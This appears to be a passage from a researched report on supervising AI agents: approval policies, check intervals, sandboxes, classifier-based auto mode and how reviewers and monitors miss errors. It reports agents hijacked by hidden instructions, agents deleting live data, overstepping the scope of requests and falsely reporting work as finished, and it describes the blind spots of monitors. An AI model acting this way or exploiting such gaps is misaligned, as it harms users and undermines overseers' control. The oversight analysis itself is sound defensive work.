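When stakes are high but the action is easy to undo, as with a large set of code edits, the agent can go ahead and the person can review the work later, when convenient. Reading a sample is usually enough to expose a mistake that the agent keeps repeating. If it has misread an instruction and spoiled a fifth of 100 edits, a careful reading of ten has about a 90% chance of finding at least one bad edit, and the person can then revert all 100. Sampling is much less useful for catching isolated mistakes, since reading a tenth of the edits finds at most about a tenth of those mistakes.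 The person also has to review the edits before other people build on them.

Small irreversible actions are the hardest to supervise economically because there are so many of them. Suppose a routine reply about a delivery has a 0.5% chance of containing a $50 mistake. Reading it for one minute costs $1 and prevents at most 25 cents of loss on average. It is better to hold such emails in the outbox for ten minutes, so that the agent or the user can withdraw one if a later step reveals a mistake. Similarly, deleted files can be kept in a recycling folder for 30 days. Where a delay is unlikely to reveal mistakes, a fixed rule also works, such as allowing refunds of up to $50 and no more than one per customer.

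The agent should ask before taking the remaining actions, which are both consequential and hard to undo, such as the database change without a snapshot. With a tested snapshot, a person can review the change afterwards instead. In the example, the attention this saves is worth more than the snapshots as long as each one costs less than about $20.

### How the policy compares with published guidance

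Waghmare and Sufi propose a finer scale, with a default for each class.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act |
| Restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
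| Irreversible | Nothing can recover it | Never act alone |

This scale agrees with the four-case policy on actions that are easy to undo and on serious irreversible ones, but differs on small irreversible ones. It puts a trivial reply to a customer in the same class as a leaked client list, so the agent would have to ask about both. Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility should supplement judgements of severity, not replace them.

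Their own figures suggest why severity matters. They applied several approval rules to records of agents on benchmark tasks, including 1,209 ordinary runs. In those runs, their reversibility rule would have stopped for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have stopped 1,895 times, so the extra detail about reversibility saved no attention. A rule that required approval only for severe actions would have stopped 1,087 times, but it did much worse against attacks. In 29 runs where hidden instructions had hijacked the agent and the researchers could identify the harmful action, the severity rule stopped that action in only 9, while the reversibility rule stopped it in all 29.

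Legal and government guidance tends to consider both risk and reversibility. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats later review as insufficient for irreversible actions, such as emails to third parties and changes to live databases, if they would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user as separate triggers for human approval. Unusual behaviour is a useful addition to the four cases because an agent that suddenly tries to delete 400 files instead of its usual four has probably misunderstood something, whichever case the action falls under.

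*AI Agents Under EU Law* also suggests making approval requests less disruptive by having the software track which of the agent's planned actions depend on the one awaiting approval and carry on with the rest. If the agent can draft tomorrow's report while a payment waits, the delay may do almost no harm, and the person can answer when they next take a break.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time. A good record in one class doesn't count towards another, and some actions always need approval. By the earlier calculation, it would take 60,000 clean database changes to justify dropping the check, so for most businesses a permanent approval requirement is close to what the calculation supports, even for an agent that never seems to fail.

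### Actions that only look reversible

The policy depends on classifying each action correctly, which is difficult. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can call. When one of them reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of the reviewer's 148 ratings matched the draft classification. Of the rest, 67 rated the tool as harder to reverse and 6 as easier. The reviewer mostly approved ratings that the AI had suggested, so the comparison doesn't measure accuracy. But the disagreements show how much the ratings depend on assumptions, such as who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the result.

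Relying on an undo that sometimes fails can cost more than the undo saves. Suppose a database snapshot fails to restore one time in ten, and the supervisor doesn't know it. They check each change for 6.9 minutes, which would be right for a reliable snapshot, and catch 75% of the mistakes. The total cost averages $36.43 per change, compared with $31.49 for a supervisor who has no snapshot and checks for 26.5 minutes. A supervisor who assumes the snapshot always works is worse off than one without a snapshot if restoration fails more than about 8% of the time. A supervisor who knows about the one-in-ten failure rate can still benefit from the snapshot by checking for about 16 minutes, which brings the total cost to $20.81. It is therefore worth testing a snapshot now and then by restoring it.

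Recovery may also fail when it is most needed. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the agent had access to both the live data and the recovery data. Such a backup protects against a broken disk but not against an agent that deletes everything it can access. Tests might not reveal the problem, because the backup restores correctly until the agent deletes it.

Disclosure is easy to overlook because an action that seems only to read can cause it. When an agent fetches a web page, the address it sends to an outside server can contain private data. In Waghmare and Sufi's hijacked runs, the simple rule about reading and writing stopped 18 of the 29 harmful actions. Catching the other 11 required treating web retrieval as a possible leak. Once an agent has read confidential files, fetching a page from an unfamiliar site should count as an action that is hard to undo.

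### Small errors that add up

A thousand internal notes a month carry $1,000 of expected loss, as much as one unprotected database change. Reading them still isn't worthwhile, because the first minute spent on each note would cost $1 and prevent about 18 cents of loss. The person would do better to fix whatever causes the errors. An hour improving the agent's instructions costs $60, and if it halves the error rate, it saves $500 in the first month.

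A greater danger is that small irreversible actions can each pass the rule but together do serious harm. The accounting agent ran up about $50,000 in charges through more than 15,000 requests. Each cost roughly $3, too little for any sensible rule to send it to a person.

*The Controllability Trap* (2026), a governance proposal for military agents, includes a safeguard that would also suit offices. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible), and the agent keeps a running total. When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must stop and ask for fresh authorisation. It must also show which actions it plans next and how much of the limit they would use, so that the commander can intervene before the agent reaches it.

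A business could track the total in dollars. With a $500 limit on unrecoverable charges, the accounting agent would have stopped after about 150 requests, in under a minute and at 1% of the eventual bill. A running total also catches an agent that splits one large payment into many small ones. The limit should cover all the agents that draw on the same account, because ten agents with a $500 limit each can lose $5,000 before any of them needs approval.

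## When should a person look in on a long task?

An agent can work for hours without taking any action risky enough to need approval. But if it misreads a file in the first ten minutes, it may have to redo everything it built from that file. Someone who looks in often will catch the mistake sooner, but will also spend time often checking work that has nothing wrong with it.

Suppose the agent has a constant hazard rate, *h*, which is the chance of a misjudgement per minute of its work. A person looks in every *T* minutes at a cost of *c* per look, and each minute that the agent works after a mistake wastes *r*. The looks cost *c*/*T* per minute. A mistake can happen at any point between two looks, so on average it wastes half an interval, or *T*/2 minutes of work. The total cost per minute is therefore

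*c*/*T* + *hrT*/2.

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

*T*\* = √(2*c*/(*hr*)).

Suppose a look takes two minutes at $1 a minute, the agent makes a mistake once every 100 minutes on average, and wasted work costs 25 cents a minute in computing charges and delay. With *c* = 2, *h* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.25, the best interval between looks is 40 minutes. Looks and wasted work then cost $3 an hour each. If the hazard rate were a quarter as high, the best interval would only double, to 80 minutes, and the total cost would halve.

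The exact timing doesn't matter much. Looking in every 20 minutes or every 80 costs $7.50 an hour instead of $6, so the person can usually wait for a break in their own work. The formula overstates the waste slightly, because a second mistake in the same interval spoils work that was already useless. Allowing for this moves the best interval to about 47 minutes but saves only about 1%.

The fact that people miss mistakes matters more. If a person catches a share *d* of the mistakes present at each look, the best interval becomes √(*c*/(*hr*(1/*d* − ½))). Someone who catches half of them should look in every 23 minutes, because each look is another chance to notice what they missed before.

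Engineers use the same square-root formula to decide how often a long computation should save its progress. A crash destroys the work done since the last save, while an agent's mistake spoils the work that follows it until someone next checks. A crash is also obvious at once, but an agent's mistake can stay hidden until a check, like a fault in a railway track or a drain. Zhou and colleagues draw on research about inspecting tracks and drains.

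All of this applies only to work the agent can redo. Steps that are hard to undo still need a check beforehand, whatever the schedule.

### Checks in the middle of a short task

Zhou and colleagues based their own model on how the eight people in their first study dealt with mistakes. The participants usually followed the same pattern:

1. They confirmed whether the final result was what they wanted.
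2. If it was wrong, they diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one.
3. They corrected the agent by explaining how to fix it.
4. They waited while the agent redid the work from that step onward.

The model's inputs are the chance that the agent gets each step right, the time a person takes to confirm the work so far, the time they take to inspect one step during diagnosis, and the time the agent takes to redo a step. The time spent explaining a correction doesn't affect when the person should check, because every mistake needs an explanation whenever it is found.

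The calculation starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards. At each step, it compares every possible position for the next check and selects the one with the shortest expected remaining time. Unlike the square-root formula, it allows some steps to be riskier than others. In a simulated 16-step task, the agent was right 75% of the time on steps six to nine and at least 90% of the time on the other steps. The best schedule put more of its checks around those four riskier steps.

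The 48-person study described earlier tested this model. Participants supervised online shopping, image editing and a cooking game twice each, once with checks at the points set using the model and once with a single check at the end. The agent made its mistake at the same point both times. The intermediate checks reduced the average time from 265 seconds to 229 (13.54%), and 81% of participants preferred them. Each check also took 38% less time because participants had fewer steps to think about.

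Intermediate checks cut the time taken by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. This suggests looking in soon after the start, when a misunderstanding of the instructions would show up. In the 40-minute example, a two-minute look after five minutes could save 35 minutes of wasted work, worth $8.75, so the look is worthwhile only if there is at least a 23% chance that the agent has misunderstood. If the person is about to leave the agent alone for eight hours, a chance of about 2% is enough.

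The 13.54% is probably too high for ordinary use, even for agents as accurate as Zhou and colleagues assumed. Every run in the comparison contained a mistake. They assumed that agents get between 87.5% and 93% of steps right, depending on the task. At those rates, about a third of runs would contain no mistakes, and extra checks on those runs would only take up time. The model also counts the agent's running time as the person's time, which makes sense for someone who waits the four minutes. Someone who does other work in the meantime loses less time when the agent redoes a step, but more when a check interrupts them.

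The assumed accuracy is also out of date. It matched benchmarks on which models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 often completed only 30% to 60% of tasks, and today's agents are far more reliable on tasks this short. In a simulation of the 16-step task under the model, the agent needed a check after nearly every step when it got 70% or fewer of the steps right, but only a single check at the end when it got 99% right. The square-root formula gives similar results for that task, with a check about every four steps at 91% accuracy and every 12 at 99%.

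Better agents may still need intermediate checks, because people give them longer tasks. If the hazard rate falls to a tenth and tasks become ten times as long, each task is as likely to go wrong as before. The best interval between checks becomes about 3.2 times as long, so the person should look in about three times as often per task, but a third as often per hour.

### Does the risk stay constant during a task?

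The formula assumes that an agent is as likely to go wrong in its fifth hour as in its first. Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that this might be roughly true when risk is measured per minute a person would need for the task. An agent that succeeds at half of ten-hour tasks would then succeed at a quarter of 20-hour tasks. If it also works ten times as fast as a person, its hazard rate is about 0.012 per minute of its own running time, close to the 0.01 in the example. This calculation simplifies by treating every failed task as the result of one misjudgement.

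Ord has since changed position, concluding in 2026 that hazard rates decline as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish this, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks have a hazard rate of 3% a minute and the other half 0.1%, for an average of 1.55% at the start. After an hour, most of the runs without a mistake are on the easy tasks, so the average among those runs has fallen to about 0.5%, even though neither rate has changed.

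The explanation hardly matters to a supervisor who can't tell the two kinds of task apart. An hour without errors is evidence that the task is one of the easy ones, but only if the supervisor has checked the work. With the other numbers unchanged, they should start by looking in about every 32 minutes and lengthen the interval to about 55 minutes after such an hour.

Zhao also used repeated attempts at the same tasks to separate difficulty from changes in risk. This analysis found no clear sign that the risk falls during a task, and for several leading models it suggested that the risk rises. These results depend on the opening steps of a long task being as hard as the same steps in a short one, and Zhao's own experiments show that this can be false. In one experiment, a small open model working through a chain of sums got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the task had 24 steps,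 but in only 72% when it had 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions.

When the model was given the second half as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate answer, its error rate fell back to that of a short task. The experiments used two small models and no agents, so the result may not hold for agents. If it does, a look is worth more than the formula implies, because the person can restart the agent from a point they have verified. The best time to look would then be when the agent finishes a separable piece of work, such as part of a program, even if that is a few minutes off schedule.

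### Looking more often when a run goes badly

Checking at a fixed interval is a compromise between runs that need almost no supervision and runs that need a lot. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference using a coding agent and 300 software bugs. A second AI model acted as the inspector, reading the agent's recent steps at regular intervals and giving it advice.

Without an inspector, the agent had fixed 145 of the bugs and failed on 155. On the 155 it had failed, inspecting every 15 steps instead of every 3 cut the success rate from 23.87% to 14.19%. On the other 145, the success rate stayed above 88% at every inspection interval. Frequent inspection therefore did little for those tasks, but raised their computing use by half.

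A supervisor doesn't know in advance which kind of run they have. Wang and colleagues therefore built Cadence, a system that adjusts the interval between inspections during the run. It first inspects after five steps. If the agent is on track or has made only a minor slip, the next interval is two steps longer, up to a maximum of 20. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, Cadence discards the agent's next action and resets the interval to five steps.

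In a test with a weaker coding model, the agent fixed 17% of the bugs on its own and 42.3% with Cadence. The same kind of intervention at fixed intervals, without Cadence's adaptive schedule, produced most of that gain.

| When the software inspects | Bugs fixed | Inspections per task |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3 steps | 45.7% | 12.5 |
| Every 5 steps | 42.0% | 8.0 |
| Every 7 steps | 33.3% | 5.1 |
| Adaptive schedule | 42.3% | 5.9 |

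The adaptive schedule did as well as inspecting every five steps, with about a quarter fewer inspections. Inspecting every three steps may have been slightly better, but the difference could be chance. The extra inspections may cost too little to matter if software makes them. If a person made them at $2 each, they would cost about $13 per task and fix three more bugs in every hundred, which is worthwhile only if fixing a bug is worth more than about $390. Saving inspections is therefore worth more when people make them than when software does, provided people can judge how a run is going as well as the inspector did.

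Waiting for an alarm is riskier than looking in. Wang and colleagues also tried a monitor that stepped in only when the agent's actions matched a known pattern of trouble, such as repeating the same steps. The monitor never stepped in on 35 of the 152 tasks the agent failed. In those runs, the agent typically appeared to make normal progress while changing the wrong piece of code, making a faulty repair or fixing only part of the problem.

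Past mistakes are a useful warning sign because mistakes tend to cluster. Of the 78 coding sessions in the test set that Yan and colleagues examined, 49 had no errors, 21 had one, and the other eight had 31 in total. The 270 failures in their benchmark records were also clustered. They occurred in 159 of the 950 runs, but if they had been scattered at random over runs of equal length, about 235 runs would have had at least one.

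They then compared two kinds of statistical model. One used background information, such as how long the session had been going. The other also let each error temporarily raise the expected rate of further errors, and it predicted errors better in both sets of records. This evidence is exploratory, though. Only 23 errors in the coding sessions followed an earlier one, and in an earlier test with fewer sessions, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

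Errors may cluster because one leads to the next, as when an agent wrongly believes a package is missing and makes several bad decisions as a result, or because some sessions are harder than others. Either way, the person should look again sooner after finding a mistake. If the hazard rate is four times higher for a while, the best interval falls from 40 minutes to 20. The cause matters more in deciding what else to do. Correcting a false belief may be enough, but if the session is hard, the person may have to take over the difficult part.

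Yan and colleagues also modelled when a person should take control and hand it back, but their results come entirely from a simulated project. In the simulation, errors trigger further errors, human time is expensive and each handover carries a fee. A program learned by trial and error when to switch control. The urgency it assigned to a human takeover rose after errors and faded during quiet periods.

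In simulations that began with the AI in charge, the person was in control for 46% of the time under the standard settings. This share fell to 1% when errors were half as likely to trigger others, and rose to 74% when they were one and a half times as likely. Raising the fixed part of the cost of human time from 25% below the standard setting to 25% above cut the person's share from 76% to 14%. These results show how a supervisor should respond if checking makes errors less likely to trigger others. The simulation assumes that it does, and the records of real agents don't test this.

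### How many agents can one person supervise?

A person who looks in on an agent for two minutes every 40 has plenty of time for other agents. Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle the fan-out, and estimate it as

fan-out = (time an agent can be left alone ÷ time each check takes) + 1.

In the example, one person can supervise 40/2 + 1 = 21 agents. While one agent works alone for 40 minutes, the person has time to look at 20 others for two minutes each.

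21 agents is too many to plan for, because the calculation assumes that every look takes two minutes. With a hazard rate of 0.01, about a third of the looks will come after a mistake. If finding and correcting the mistake takes another six minutes, the average look takes four minutes. The person also has to remember what each agent was doing. *ParallelPilot*, a study of developers who run several coding agents at once, quotes one developer who got back to the first agent and could no longer remember or find what they had told it.

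| What a look includes | Average time per look | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| Looking only | 2 minutes | 21 |
| Looking and correcting mistakes | 4 minutes | 11 |
| The same, plus two minutes to switch between agents | 6 minutes | 7 |

Even seven agents are too many for someone who has other work to do. Agents don't need attention at evenly spaced times, so queues form. In a standard queueing model, where running times and the length of looks vary at random around these averages, each of the seven agents waits about eight minutes for the person, who is busy 77% of the time. With four agents, the wait falls to about three minutes and the person has half their time free. If the agents keep working instead of waiting, they go longer between looks, and more work is wasted when something has gone wrong.

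A person with many agents should look at each one less often. Including the cost of switching between agents, a look costs $4 even if it finds nothing, which raises the best interval between looks from 40 minutes to 57. The fan-out, or number of agents one person can supervise, then rises to about nine, but each mistake wastes more work.

In practice, people run fewer agents than this. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers at a research organisation for *ParallelPilot*, and eight of them usually ran three sessions at once. Each developer's maximum was generally between three and eight, although one could delegate small, separate jobs to 20 cloud sessions. Some had found agents stuck on a question nobody had noticed.

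One likely reason for the low numbers is that many agents can't be left alone for 40 minutes. If an agent stops to ask a question every five minutes and each answer takes three minutes, the fan-out is only 2.7. The work also has to divide into separate jobs. One developer found that when agents made overlapping changes to the same project, reconciling them took longer than doing the jobs one after another.

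Better tools help somewhat. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers two sets of six small programming jobs, with 20 minutes for each set. With their usual kind of tools, the developers on average ran 2.31 agents at once at their busiest and finished 4.19 jobs. With software that planned the work, kept notes and showed which agents needed attention, they ran 3.25 agents and finished 5.69 jobs. However, they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. They also didn't have to review the code or merge the changes, and a developer who had to do both could probably manage fewer agents.

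## How much of the checking can software do?

One person can closely supervise only a few agents, but software can do some of the checking. The four main ways to do this are listed here from most to least reliable.

| Method | What it can guarantee | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The agent can't affect anything outside a closed environment | Mistakes inside the environment |
| Exact tests and proof checkers | The result meets a condition that somebody wrote down | Failures nobody thought to test for |
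| Fixed rules | The agent can't take the listed actions | Harmful actions that aren't on the list |
| AI reviewers | Nothing, though they can judge any kind of action | Some mistakes of every kind |

Jarmak recommends using the simplest mechanism that can do each check. If a test can show whether a program works, asking an AI reviewer instead only adds another source of error.

### Isolation and fixed rules

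A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can run commands without reaching the rest of the computer or the network. The agent makes as many mistakes as before, but they do less damage. The PocketOS agent, for example, could not have deleted the live database if it had run in a sandbox where it couldn't reach the access token. In the earlier example, a reachable credential added $10 of expected loss to every internal note. If setting up a sandbox without that credential takes half an hour ($30), it pays for itself after three notes.

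Many tasks need access to systems outside the sandbox, though. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A sandbox can stop an agent that answers customers from deleting the customer database, but the agent has to be able to send email, so the sandbox can't stop it from sending a bad reply.

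Fixed rules, such as the $500 spending limit suggested for the accounting agent, give the same answer every time, but they work only for conditions that software can recognise exactly. Many programmers write security rules in a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimated that the product's built-in controls could cover at most about 17% of such rules, and human labelling suggested a lower share. "Never commit secrets", for instance, depends on what a file contains, which the permission settings don't inspect. An agent may overlook a rule that the controls can't enforce.

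### What exact checks make possible

With a good enough test, one person can supervise a lot of work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year to translate it. Claude took 11 days, with Sumner monitoring the work.

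Bun already had a test suite that made about a million checks. The tests were written in a third language, so they could run unchanged on the new version. Nobody could have read the whole translation in that time. At 500 lines an hour, reading the more than one million added lines would take at least 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

Sumner instead focused on the process that produced the code. He spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Two minutes into the first full run, agents sharing a copy of the project began disrupting each other's unfinished work, so he had the instructions changed to forbid the commands that caused the problem. Fixing an instruction once takes much less work than fixing its effects in hundreds of files.

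Besides the tests, two other instances of Claude reviewed each change. They couldn't see the reasoning behind it and were told to assume the change was wrong. They caught bugs that the compiler had accepted, including one that would have released the same memory twice. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but there is some outside evidence that the new version works. In July, Willison (2026) found signs of it inside the released copy of Claude Code, which suggests that it was already running on millions of devices.

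Mathematics allows even stricter checks. The program Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician held a five-year grant to do the same job.

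According to Anthropic's technical report, a small team started the attempt, and people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. That line is nearly all a person has to check. If an agent states an intermediate theorem wrongly, it may waste time, but it can't make Lean accept a false conclusion. This guarantee depends on Lean itself, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let a false proof through.

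The new Bun had to behave like the old one, and a theorem states exactly what its proof must establish, but few tasks are specified so completely. For a new feature, somebody has to write the tests first, and the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* show how much those tests can miss. An agent's own report that it has finished can't replace them. Jarmak describes 1,750 runs in which one model submitted work every time, but only 44% of it passed an external test.

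### Auto mode, an AI reviewer in place of the prompt

No exact test can show whether a user would want a particular branch deleted. Claude Code's auto mode leaves such decisions to an AI model. Auto mode began replacing approval prompts as the default in August 2026, and by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

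Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead without a check. So do actions covered by narrow permissions the user has set.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead.
3. Everything else goes to an AI classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. The second runs only if the first flags an action, and it reasons through the case before making the final decision. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't.

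If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person. A false alarm therefore usually makes the agent try once more without requiring the user's attention.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and on the 52 real overeager actions described earlier.

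| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17% is uncertain because it is based on only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. The 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

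### How good would a person have to be?

Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At the measured rates, auto mode catches about 8 of the 10 and raises 40 false alarms. A person who spends five seconds approving each action needs almost 14 hours, which costs $833 at $1 a minute.

That person would have to detect more than 83% of dangerous actions to catch more than auto mode does. The threshold would be 70% or 91% if auto mode's true miss rate were at one end of the interval or the other. A perfect reviewer would catch only 1.7 more dangerous actions than auto mode, so the average loss from each would have to be above about $490 to justify 14 hours of work. For a reviewer who catches 90%, the average loss would have to be above about $1,190. These figures ignore false alarms by either the reviewer or auto mode.

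Real reviewers fall well short of this. The best-informed group in Hossain's experiment caught 76% of unsafe actions but took about 33 seconds over each decision. At that speed, reviewers would need 92 hours for 10,000 approvals and would catch fewer dangerous actions than auto mode.

In the same example, the first stage alone would catch one more dangerous action but raise about 810 more false alarms. The second stage is therefore worth having only if the average loss from a dangerous action is less than about 780 times the cost of a false alarm, or $78 if a false alarm costs 10 cents in computing and delay. For actions that could each lose $100,000, using the first stage alone would cost less even if every false alarm took an hour of someone's time. This is only a rough guide, because the difference between the stages is based on about five of the 52 actions.

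Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger test. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

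Unlike the earlier experiments, this one had rare dangerous prompts and some long sessions. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a programmer protecting real work may do better than 13.6%. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. But a programmer would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match auto mode on these commands.

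Evidence from real use points in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because an AI model graded the harm, and people who choose auto mode may do different work from those who don't. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

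### When the request is unclear

Independent tests with vaguer instructions gave much worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, compared the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The agents cancelled jobs, restarted services and cleaned up files and branches, often without clear instructions about which ones they could touch. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%.

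The Claude Code figure comes from only 24 actions. The checker missed 13 of them the first time, then 10 and 16 when the researchers submitted the same actions twice more. Stronger models didn't reliably help. One reduced Claude Code's misses to a single action, but only because it refused to give a full judgement, which the software treats as a block. That model also blocked far more harmless actions in another test.

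For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, the rule the action broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Nothing available to the checker showed, for example, that the user wanted to delete only their own files. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, such as which owner's files the agent could delete.

| | Misses before | Misses after | Harmless actions blocked before | Harmless actions blocked after |
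|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents themselves received the sentence at the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The share of tasks that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25% to 94%. The researchers took the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct, which a sentence written by a user often would not be.

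Even so, writing the sentence is probably one of the cheapest forms of supervision. With the original requests, Claude Code made out-of-scope changes in 13 of 128 tasks. If the sentence takes 30 seconds to write and prevents all of them, it is worth writing when the average loss from such a change is more than about $5. In the branch case, adding "only my local ones" to the request would have been enough.

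### Checking what a command does

A clear request doesn't help if the checker can't tell what a command will do. The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file it reads. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Caper that saves a snapshot of the sandbox, runs the command there, and gives an AI reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

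Across 682 tasks, harm occurred in 19.7% without any approval system, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Auto mode's classifier ran on an OpenAI model here instead of Anthropic's own. Differences in the surrounding software also account for part of the gap between auto mode and Caper, since harm occurred in 10.0% of tasks when Caper ran inside Claude Code.

A second test included 102 pairs of tasks with the same request and command, where the command was harmful in one task and safe in the other. Caper's reviewer blocked 62% of the safe commands when it saw only the text of the session. With the report of what the command had done, it blocked 1%, and the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 18% to 8%. The average cost per task in the larger test rose only from 1.7 cents to 1.9 cents.

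Caper can protect only against effects inside its sandbox, so it cuts off network access while it tests a command. It is most useful for actions that a person could in principle undo but might not realise they needed to.

### Choosing which cases a person sees

Software can also decide which results need human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much review this takes, using 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each AI system answered the questions and stated its confidence in each answer as a percentage. The software accepted answers above a chosen confidence level and sent the rest to a clinician.

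If *c* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* the share of those that are right, and *h* the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right, then

overall reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*.

Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed quite different amounts of review to qualify at a reliability target of 76%.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
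| Cases sent to a clinician | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy on the cases accepted without review | 78% | 84% |
| Overall reliability | 82.8% | 85.6% |

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. Using it would save 96 reviews per 1,000 cases. The researchers set the confidence level on half the cases and tested it on the other half. They also required strong statistical evidence that reliability was above 76%, which is partly why both systems ended up well over the target.

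Choosing which cases to review by confidence saves clinicians a lot of work. If they reviewed Sonnet 5's answers at random instead, they would have to read about three-quarters of them to reach the same reliability. But across the 16 systems tested, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and the method found no acceptable cutoff short of sending every case to a clinician. A buyer who looks only at accuracy may therefore choose a system that needs much more supervision.

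No clinicians took part, so the researchers assumed that clinicians would get 90% of the reviewed cases right. These are the cases the AI system was least sure about, and they may also be hard for people. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if clinicians got at least 68% of them right, but GPT-5.4 would qualify only if they got at least 81% right. Clinicians would also never see the mistakes the AI system made confidently. With Sonnet 5, that would be about 11 of every 100 cases.

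### Work without a test

Some work has neither an exact test nor a clear request to compare the result with. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the model's score extends down to about 50%, the score expected from random guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

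The same kinds of model can translate half a million lines of code, so ability at a task with a good test is weak evidence of judgement on a task without one. A model with this record can't replace a person who has to choose which research to fund, but it might save them time by summarising the proposals or checking the calculations in them.

A majority vote could make up for weak judgement if the reviewers made their errors independently. With 13 such reviewers, each right 60% of the time, the majority would be right 77% of the time, matching the estimate for humans. But 13 copies of one model would tend to make the same errors, so their vote would be little better than asking one copy.

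### Two checkers with the same blind spots

The same problem arises whenever one AI model checks another's work. In the earlier example, two checkers that each caught 80% of misjudgements had either the same blind spots or none in common. Real checkers probably fall somewhere in between. If a share *b* of all misjudgements lies in a blind spot that both have, and they miss the others independently, together they miss

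*b* + (0.2 − *b*)² / (1 − *b*).

| Misjudgements in the shared blind spot | Missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4% |
| 5% | 7% |
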